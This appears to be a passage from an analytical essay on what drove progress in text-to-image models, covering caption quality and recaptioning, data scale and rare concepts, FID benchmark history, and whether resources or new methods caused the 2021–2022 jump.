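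PixArt-α's text encoder, T5, did not need pairs either, because it had trained only on text. *Opt-In Art* (2024) used the language model BERT for the same reason. The goal was a generator trained on almost no art, and a text encoder like CLIP's would have brought in what it had learned from paintings. But like PixArt-α, *Opt-In Art* used LLaVA's captions for SAM's photographs, and it used CLIP to find and remove the remaining art. It estimated that 32.9% of the pictures in the LAION subset behind Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain artwork, compared with about 3% in SAM. Replacing the LAION subset with SAM therefore changes what a model can learn to draw, regardless of how many pictures each contains.

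### How vague captions cause errors

In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper on OpenAI's October 2023 image generator DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues give examples of real alt-text. A picture of a bathtub had the text "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk", one of a quilt and an iron had "is he finished...just about!", and one of a jar of rhubarb had "23 (19 of 30) 1200". The researchers point out that even accurate captions usually leave out the background, the number and position of objects, their colours and sizes, and any writing in the picture.

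A diffusion model uses a caption only to the extent that the caption helps it predict the noise. Suppose the training data contains a thousand photographs of three apples on a table. If nearly all the captions say "fresh apples", the model learns to draw apples on tables but has almost no examples that connect the word "three" with three apples, so it treats the number as random. When a user asks for three apples, the model draws whatever number is common in pictures of apples.

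Position is even harder to learn from alt-text, because hardly anyone writes that the cup is to the left of the plate when readers can see it. Captions do mention colours, but "red dress" under a picture of a woman with a blue bag doesn't identify the blue object. The model can learn that red and blue are in the picture without learning which object is which colour.

### Recaptioning and DALL-E 3

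OpenAI's solution was to recaption the images. Betker's team first trained a captioner on ordinary image-caption pairs. It works like a language model that also receives CLIP's embedding of the picture. At this stage its captions resembled those on the web and left out the same details. The team then trained one version further on a small set of captions that describe only the main subject, and another on long captions that also cover the surroundings, colours, style and visible text. For the bathtub, the second version mentioned the wooden wall, three lamps, a window and a potted plant.

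To test the captions, the team trained three identical diffusion models on the same images, each for about a billion examples. One model used only the original captions, one used 95% short model-written captions, and one used 95% long model-written captions. The team then used CLIP to measure how well the generated pictures matched their prompts.

The two models trained on new captions did slightly better when the prompts were original captions and much better when they were long descriptions. The larger gain is partly expected for the model trained on long captions, since the prompts resembled its training data. CLIP scores are also unreliable for counts and for which colour belongs to which object, so this experiment doesn't directly test the errors that the new captions were supposed to fix.

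The team also tested long-caption shares of 65%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and dropped the 65% version halfway through because it was far behind. Among the others, a higher share was always better, although the differences were small. DALL-E 3 used 95%. The team kept some original captions because a generator can learn patterns in the captioner's writing, such as starting every caption with "a", and then do badly on prompts that people write.

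A model trained on long descriptions works best with long prompts, but most people write short ones. GPT-4 therefore expands the user's prompt before passing it to DALL-E 3. On DrawBench, a vision model rated 70.4% of DALL-E 3's pictures correct with the original prompts and 81.0% with the expanded ones. DALL-E 2's score rose only from 49.0% to 52.4%.

GenEval scores in Sehwag and colleagues' paper show where DALL-E 3 improved:

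| GenEval task | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing both of two objects | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Counting | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Position | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Right colour on each of two objects | 0.19 | 0.45 |

Betker and colleagues warn that captions aren't the only reason for such gains, because DALL-E 3 is also larger and has other improvements that they didn't test separately. But its remaining faults do point to the captions. Like the captioner, DALL-E 3 is unreliable about where objects are. The captioner also invented species names for plants and birds, and DALL-E 3 often draws the wrong plant when a prompt names a species. Counting may have failed to improve because vision models in 2023 could hardly count the objects in a picture. The one used to score the DrawBench pictures did no better than chance on counting.

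Caption length seems to matter a lot. When Gokaslan's team replaced the alt-text of 10 million LAION pairs with BLIP-2's short captions, FID hardly changed and the images matched their prompts only slightly better.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a bet in 2022 about how soon image models would handle prompts that combine several details. One prompt asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth. DALL-E 2 could draw all of these things but not arrange them correctly. Alexander reported in 2025 that he had won the bet. It took about three years longer to get such arrangements right than to make attractive pictures. Models had changed in many ways besides their captions by then, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from captions.

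In 2024, Sehwag and colleagues listed several recent models that used recaptioning, including Stable Diffusion 3. Recaptioning also makes pictures without any text usable for training. The PD12M dataset, described in Open Future's *PD12M* (2024), pairs 12.4 million public-domain images from museums, Wikimedia Commons and a nature website with model-written captions. Developers still use web pairs. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says only that DALL-E 3's pairs came from publicly available and licensed sources.

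### Rare things need a large collection

If 10 million pairs are enough for MS-COCO, the remaining billions may help with things that MS-COCO doesn't test. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied this with 4,029 concepts, such as "hat" or "goldfish". For each concept, they counted the pairs in five datasets that had it in both the caption and the picture, using an image-tagging program to check the pictures. Then they compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

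Performance rose with the logarithm of the count. With n for the number of matching pairs and a and b for constants that depend on the model and the test:

score ≈ a + b · log₁₀ n

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore raises the score by the same amount. If going from 10 to 100 pictures of an ocarina raises the score by one point, the next point takes 1,000 pictures, and the one after that takes 10,000.

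The pattern held when the team removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the tests, and when they studied CLIP models trained only on artificial images and captions. For image generators, the main charts show how attractive the pictures were rather than whether they matched the prompt, but automatic and human ratings of that match followed similar trends.

More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in every dataset. The team collected 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake, into a test called "Let It Wag!". CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Stable Diffusion models drew the wrong bird for "chuck-will's-widow" and seemed unable to depict an ocarina.

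Suppose one pair in a million shows a certain bird. CC12M would then contain about 12 examples, LAION-400M about 400, and LAION-5B's English pairs about 2,300. By the formula, moving from CC12M to LAION-400M brings the gain of about one and a half tenfold steps, and moving on to LAION-5B adds a smaller gain of about three quarters of a step. This fits the CommonCanvas results, because the objects in MS-COCO are common enough to appear many times even in 10 million pairs.

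The formula describes how many pictures a model needs for one way of learning, not for all of them. Textual inversion can teach a trained model to draw a new toy from three to five photographs. A model that already draws toys needs few examples of a particular one if someone trains it on those examples directly, rather than mixing them in with billions of others.

Udandarao and colleagues also counted pairs whose picture and caption had no concept in common. These made up 36% of the YFCC100M subset and about 17% of CC3M and CC12M, but only 5% of LAION-400M, probably because LAION-400M was filtered with CLIP.

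### Choosing pairs or adding more

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, held the network and the training compute fixed and varied only the data. They found about 88 billion possible image-text pairs in Common Crawl's snapshots from 2014 to 2022, tried to download some 40 billion of them, and ended up with a pool of 12.8 billion. Anyone can propose a way to filter this pool and train a CLIP model on the result. The table compares models of the same size, each trained on 13 billion examples counting repeats:

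| Training data | Pairs | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection for CLIP | 0.4 billion | 75.5% |
| LAION-400M | 0.4 billion | 72.8% |
| LAION-5B, English | 2.3 billion | 73.1% |
| DataComp's best selection | 1.4 billion | 79.2% |

Using nearly six times as many LAION pairs raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, while choosing better pairs raised it by about six points. DataComp's best filter improved accuracy by 6.9 points over the unfiltered pool. Reaching 78.0% with LAION's pairs required a larger network and about six times as much training compute.

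More pairs do help if the model and the training run grow with them. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) trained CLIP models on up to 2 billion LAION pairs and found that performance improved predictably with more data, larger models and more compute. But models with the same design improved at different rates on OpenAI's data and on LAION's, so the choice of pairs affects how much a model gains from extra scale. Both studies tested models that match images with captions. An image generator may gain more from good captions, since OpenAI left out CLIP's noisier pairs when it trained DALL-E 2's generator.

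### What a team in 2021 could have done

Most of the photographs behind CommonCanvas were on Flickr by 2014. A lab in 2021 could have downloaded them, but it could not have captioned them the same way, because BLIP-2 and LLaVA came out in 2023. Both rely on earlier models trained on hundreds of millions of web pairs.

It could have paid people to write captions instead. At the hypothetical ten cents per caption, 25 million captions would have cost $2.5 million, and descriptions as long as LLaVA's would probably have cost several times as much. A large company could have afforded that. But nobody had yet shown that dense captions could replace a larger collection, and alt-text was nearly free, so paying for captions would have been a strange bet.

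The other option was to use fewer web pairs. CC12M, T5's text encoder and guided diffusion models all existed by the end of 2021, so a team could have combined them. Judging by the CommonCanvas experiments, such a model might have drawn everyday scenes about as well as one trained on far more pairs, although T5 would have had to replace the LAION-trained text encoder used in those experiments. It would have been much worse at drawing rare animals, particular artists' styles and famous buildings. DALL-E mini, trained on about as many pairs, drew animals and faces badly, but it was much smaller and had other handicaps.

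Even in 2021, 400 million pairs were probably more than a generator needed for ordinary pictures. CLIP depended on them more, and it then helped to filter, caption and encode the data for later models. A team that trains a generator cheaply today can download those models, so its costs don't include the pairs or GPU time used to train them.

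## Whether resources or ideas caused the jump

The rapid progress of 2021 and 2022 has two simple explanations. It was resource-driven if image-caption pairs and computing power became plentiful enough for methods that researchers already knew. It was idea-driven if new methods got more out of pairs and chips that were already there. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Resource-driven | Idea-driven |
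|---|---|---|
| Timing | Data or computing power arrives last | A method arrives last |
| Replication | Other teams need similar resources but can use other methods | Other teams need the method but can manage with fewer resources |
| Old method, new data | Large improvement | Small improvement |
| New method, old data | Small improvement | Large improvement |

An overhang combines the two. The method arrives last, as in an idea-driven jump, but it achieves little without the large stock of resources.

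### Whether there was a jump at all

FID scores on MS-COCO, where lower is better, provide the longest record of progress. One column of the table lists scores for models trained on MS-COCO's own pictures and captions, and the other lists zero-shot scores. Most of the figures come from Nichol and colleagues and Yu and colleagues. The Stable Diffusion figure comes from *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (2023).

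| Date | Model | Type | Trained on MS-COCO | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AttnGAN | GAN | 35.49 | |
| 2019 | DM-GAN | GAN | 32.64 | |
| August 2020 | DF-GAN | GAN | 21.42 | |
| January 2021 | DALL-E | Tokens | | about 28 |
| January 2021 | XMC-GAN | GAN | 9.33 | |
| May 2021 | CogView | Tokens | | 27.1 |
| November 2021 | LAFITE | GAN | 8.12 | 26.94 |
| December 2021 | GLIDE | Diffusion | | 12.24 |
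| March 2022 | Make-A-Scene | Tokens | 7.55 | 11.84 |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Diffusion | | 10.39 |
| May 2022 | Imagen | Diffusion | | 7.27 |
| June 2022 | Parti | Tokens | 3.22 | 7.23 |
| October 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion | | 9.22 |

Real photographs from one part of MS-COCO score 2.47 when compared with those from another part, so that is roughly the best score a model can get.

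DALL-E did not improve on the best earlier score. XMC-GAN, which came out the same month, made the largest improvement of any model trained on the older MS-COCO dataset. Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on billions of image-caption pairs, only matched XMC-GAN's score.

AI Impacts, a project that studies past technologies to help forecast AI, measures a jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. It looked for jumps of at least ten years. GANs improved by about 14 points in the two and a half years before DF-GAN. At that rate, XMC-GAN's further 12 points would have taken about two years, or about four if one compares ratios instead of differences. Both estimates are under ten years, so there was no discontinuity by this measure.

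The zero-shot scores look more like a jump. They hardly moved between January and November 2021, then fell by more than half with GLIDE. But ten months is too short to establish a trend. GLIDE used the same pairs as DALL-E, so new data can't have caused the drop.

Saharia and colleagues list DALL-E's FID as 17.89, which would put it ahead of every GAN of 2020, but that score needs correcting. Ding and colleagues give DALL-E an FID of 27.5 and an Inception Score of 17.9, as do Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *LAFITE*. Most likely, someone copied the Inception Score into the FID column.

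### What FID misses

Scores in the two columns of the table are hard to compare because a model trained on MS-COCO has a large advantage when tested on it, as LAFITE's two scores show. Methods for making the real photographs square also differ. Nichol and colleagues, like the DALL-E team before them, cut a square from the middle of each photograph, while most earlier text-to-image papers squeezed the whole photograph into a square.

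Zero-shot scores also depend on the training data. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) argues that models score better when their training data resembles MS-COCO, whose captions average 17 tokens and whose pictures are mostly photographs. Most of that paper's own training data has captions averaging 100 tokens, and one of its sources consists mainly of stylised art. Ding and colleagues suspected something similar about DALL-E, whose data included many cartoons and computer-rendered pictures. The variety in that data let DALL-E draw a hedgehog in a Christmas sweater, but it may have lowered the model's MS-COCO score.

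Even real pictures can score badly on FID. Yu and colleagues' search program, which returned an existing picture from Parti's training data for each caption, scored 17.97, much worse than GLIDE. It often returned the same picture for similar captions, and a lack of variety worsens FID.

Human raters saw large differences between models whose FID scores were close. Parti's FID was only two points better than XMC-GAN's, but people preferred its pictures 91.7% of the time for realism and 90.5% for caption match. Many of XMC-GAN's few wins on realism came when Parti had drawn a cartoon. On a test with longer captions, XMC-GAN, which had trained on that dataset while Parti had not, had a slightly better FID (14.12 against 15.97), although Parti's pictures looked much better. Yu and colleagues called this a cautionary tale about relying on FID alone.

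The clearest change was in the range of prompts that models could handle. The earlier GANs could draw little beyond birds or everyday scenes, but DALL-E accepted almost any prompt and often drew something recognisable. The size of this change is hard to measure, because the prompt sets designed to test range, DrawBench and PartiPrompts, date from 2022.

### Which ingredient arrived last

The table dates the main ingredients and compares the first DALL-E with Stable Diffusion.

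| Ingredient | Kind | Available from | DALL-E | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text on web pages | Resource | 1990s | Yes | Yes |
| Common Crawl | Resource | 2008 | Not disclosed | Yes |
| Diffusion | Idea | 2015, practical in 2020 | No | Yes |
| Transformers | Idea | 2017 | Yes | Yes, for the prompt |
| Turning pictures into tokens | Idea | 2017 | Yes | No, but a related method |
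| GPUs with fast 16-bit arithmetic | Resource | 2017 | Yes | Yes, a newer type |
| CC3M | Resource | 2018 | Yes | No |
| Splitting a large model across GPUs, compressing gradients | Idea | 2019 | Yes | Not needed at its size |
| Contrastive image-text training | Idea | 2020 | Only to rank pictures | Yes |
| Guidance | Idea | 2021 | No | Yes |
| LAION's open pairs | Resource | 2021 and 2022 | No | Yes |

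For DALL-E, nearly all the ideas were in place by 2019, and the remaining work was collecting the image-caption pairs and paying for the training. CLIP came later, but DALL-E could generate pictures without it. For Stable Diffusion, the last idea was guidance and the last resource was LAION-5B, released only five months before the model. The timing therefore supports the resource-driven explanation for DALL-E but is inconclusive for Stable Diffusion.

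### Could someone have built DALL-E in 2018 or 2019?

Any answer is a judgement, since nobody can run those years again with a different decision.

The best argument that DALL-E could have been built earlier is that at least one company already had the data and the chips. By 2018, Google had processed 5 billion web images with alt-text to make CC3M. Ramesh and colleagues chose the size of their dataset to resemble JFT-300M, a collection of labelled images that Google was already using in 2017. The richest labs also had enough computing power. DALL-E's training took an estimated 4 × 10²² operations, and DeepMind had used several times as many for the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

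With a more ordinary amount of compute, DALL-E would have been a smaller model. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a comparable project two years before DALL-E would have had about a seventeenth as much compute (4.1² ≈ 17), or 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. That is enough to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters on one pass through 250 million pairs, at six operations per parameter per token. A model of that size would also have mostly avoided the problem with 16-bit training, which appeared above a billion parameters.

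The argument against this is that a manager in 2018 would have had little reason to spend a large budget on predicting image tokens from alt-text. OpenAI's GPT-2, the first language model to show convincingly what a large transformer could do with text, appeared in 2019. The image and music results that encouraged Ramesh and colleagues date from 2020. Even then, the largest model that predicted images pixel by pixel was limited to pictures of 96 by 96 pixels.

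An earlier team would also have had no CLIP to select its best pictures, so its results would have made a weaker impression.

A smaller and less reliable DALL-E was probably possible in 2019. In 2018, an attempt would have been unlikely to succeed, because the team would have had to work out several training methods that others published in 2019. The idea was probably not hard to find once large transformers had been shown to work, since Ding and colleagues also had it and wrote that it "comes naturally".

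None of this applies to GLIDE or Stable Diffusion, because a team building either one in 2019 would also have had to make diffusion practical and invent guidance.

### Old methods with new data

DALL-E is a test of the resource-driven explanation because it applied methods from 2017 to a new dataset of 250 million image-caption pairs. It produced a far wider range of pictures than any earlier model. The resource-driven explanation predicts this large improvement, although the improvement did not show up in FID.

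The result is less clear for GANs. Zhou and colleagues trained a GAN connected to CLIP on CC3M's 3.3 million pairs, using four GPUs. Its zero-shot FID was slightly better than DALL-E's, although it had 75 million trainable parameters, less than 1% of DALL-E's. But CLIP had learned from 400 million pairs, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so the GAN benefited from a large collection without training on it.

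They also measured how much CLIP helped. In models trained on MS-COCO, they compared it with RoBERTa, a language model that had learned from text alone:

| What the GAN used | FID |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 29.55 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 16.21 |
| CLIP's text and image encoders | 8.62 |

The rest of the system stayed largely the same, so most of this gain came from what CLIP had learned from web pairs. The gain does not show that a GAN needs CLIP, because XMC-GAN did nearly as well with another language model.

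In 2023 Minguk Kang and colleagues trained a GAN directly on web image-caption pairs. Simply enlarging an existing design made training unstable, so they redesigned it. The resulting model, GigaGAN, had a billion parameters and was trained on LAION's pairs and another web collection. Its zero-shot FID was 9.09, about the same as Stable Diffusion 1.5's. GANs could therefore make use of large collections, but probably not with their 2020 designs.

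### New methods with old data

XMC-GAN, by contrast, improved the method without new data. It more than halved DF-GAN's FID on photographs and captions that had been public since 2014, but it couldn't draw a wider range of things because the data contained nothing else to learn from.

*Make-A-Scene* (2022) used more varied data but still did not rely on a new large collection. Its 35 million pairs came from CC3M, CC12M and parts of YFCC100M and RedCaps. The model generates tokens as DALL-E does, but first produces a rough layout that marks which areas are sky, grass or a person. It also gives extra weight to faces and uses guidance.

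Make-A-Scene's zero-shot FID was slightly better than GLIDE's, though it was trained on about a seventh as many image-caption pairs. The team also trained its own version of DALL-E with the same number of parameters and the same type of tokenizer, which scored 34.60. Raters preferred Make-A-Scene's pictures to that version's 81.0% of the time for realism and 65.9% for caption match.

The team also added the improvements one at a time, this time with MS-COCO in the training data:

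| Model | FID |
|---|---|
| Basic token model | 18.01 |
| With layouts | 19.16 |
| With attention to faces | 14.45 |
| With guidance | 7.55 |

Guidance reduced FID more than the other two changes combined. This is strong evidence that better methods could produce much better pictures from public data. The later experiments with 10 million LAION pairs also support this conclusion for ordinary scenes, but not for rare objects.

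### Three steps with different causes

The evidence is easier to interpret if one separates three things that happened between 2021 and 2022.

The first general model came mostly from greater resources. Ramesh and colleagues scaled up known methods and concluded that improving generalisation through scale "may be a useful driver for progress". The engineering problems they had to solve were also problems of scale.

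The gain in quality came mostly from ideas. GLIDE beat DALL-E when trained on the same image-caption pairs with roughly the same compute, and guidance improved it more than a twelvefold increase in model size did. Resources also contributed. Imagen benefited from a large language model that Google had already trained, and Parti's pictures improved as the model grew. Diffusion was not essential, since Parti matched Imagen's FID without it, but both models used guidance and large private collections of image-caption pairs.

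**The spread to the public** depended as much on companies' decisions about access as on resources or ideas. Stable Diffusion relied on open data, CLIP's published weights and a compact design, and a startup could afford to train it. But OpenAI had kept the full GLIDE model private, so part of what looked like sudden progress in 2022 was the public seeing capabilities that already existed.

### What studies of algorithmic progress add

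Researchers have tried to separate the effects of ideas and computing power more carefully in language models. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the computing power used for training grew by a factor of about 10 million, so by this estimate both had large effects, but computing power had the larger one.

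Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the estimated 22,000-fold saving in computation. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together these improvements saved less than a factor of ten. Other innovations from the literature accounted for less than another factor of ten, which left most of the estimate unexplained.

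They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the large models of 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes bring larger gains at larger scale. The extrapolation is long, since their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters.

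Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, likewise write that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute.

These studies are about text, so they aren't direct evidence about image generators, but DALL-E used a transformer too. If the transformer's advantage also grows with scale for image tokens, it would have looked only moderately useful on the small caption datasets of 2017 and much better after training on hundreds of millions of pairs. That would help explain the gap of more than three years between the transformer and DALL-E.

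### Why the two causes may not have shares

A common objection is that resources and ideas multiply each other, so asking how much each contributed makes no sense. Suppose a score of picture quality depends on the method and the amount of data like this:

| | Little data | Much data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 4 |
| New method | 5 | 20 |

How much of the 19-point rise is credited to data depends on whether data or the method is counted first. If data is counted first, it adds 3 points and the method adds 16, so data gets 16% of the credit. If the method is counted first, it adds 4 points and data adds 15, so data gets 79%.

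In this version of the problem, the credit can be divided using logarithms. Data multiplies the score by 4 and the method multiplies it by 5, whichever is added first. On a log scale, data therefore gets 46% of the credit and the method gets 54%.

But this works only if the method helps equally at every scale. If the new method scored 1.5 instead of 5 with little data, it would multiply the score by 1.5 with little data and by 5 with much data. Its logarithmic share would be 14% if it came first and 54% if it came second, and neither figure is more correct.

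The same choice arises in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Its main estimate of algorithmic progress assumes that an innovation brings the same gain at every level of training compute. Its appendix considers the alternative, that the gain can grow substantially with compute.

Researchers can test whether the shares depend on the order in which changes are added, and GLIDE happens to include such a test for guidance and model size. It reports Elo ratings for a small and a large model, each with and without guidance. Adding Elo points multiplies the odds of winning a comparison, so Elo is already a logarithmic scale. For realism, guidance added 160 points to the small model and 157 to the large one, or about 60% of the total improvement in either order.

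For caption match, guidance added 207 points to the small model and 168 to the large one, or 75% and 61% of the combined gain from guidance and size. The objection is partly right for caption match and hardly matters for realism. These shares compare guidance only with a twelvefold increase in size, since both models trained on the same pairs. Testing the number of pairs in the same way would require a guided and an unguided model, each trained on a small and a large collection.

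Even where it makes no sense to assign each cause a share of the credit, one can still ask what would have happened without it. The models of 2022 would have drawn far fewer things without the large collections of image-caption pairs, whereas removing guidance would have made their images less convincing but barely reduced the range of things they could draw.

### Whether "overhang" is the right word

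People who forecast AI often use the term "hardware overhang" for chips that already exist when someone discovers an algorithm that can use them. In 2020, somebody still had to find most image-caption pairs on web pages, download the pictures and throw out the bad ones, so one can reasonably object that the pairs weren't yet a stock in the way that finished chips are.

By about 2018, web image-caption pairs were like a proven oil reserve, which companies can extract profitably with existing methods. Google had already shown how to process billions of pairs, LAION's later download cost little, and ALIGN's simple filtering rules showed that collectors did not have to wait for CLIP.

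The word fits some of the resources better than others:

- The raw web pages fit loosely, because using them took months of work and some judgement about what to keep.
- Google's 5 billion images fit well, because the company already had them in hand in 2018.
- Trained models such as T5 fit best. Google published T5 in 2019, three years before Imagen used it. CLIP is an exception, because hobbyists put its weights to use within days.

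The GPUs that could have trained an earlier DALL-E were already in use. Companies were using them for Go, language models and image recognition, so a text-to-image project would have had to compete for time on the machines.
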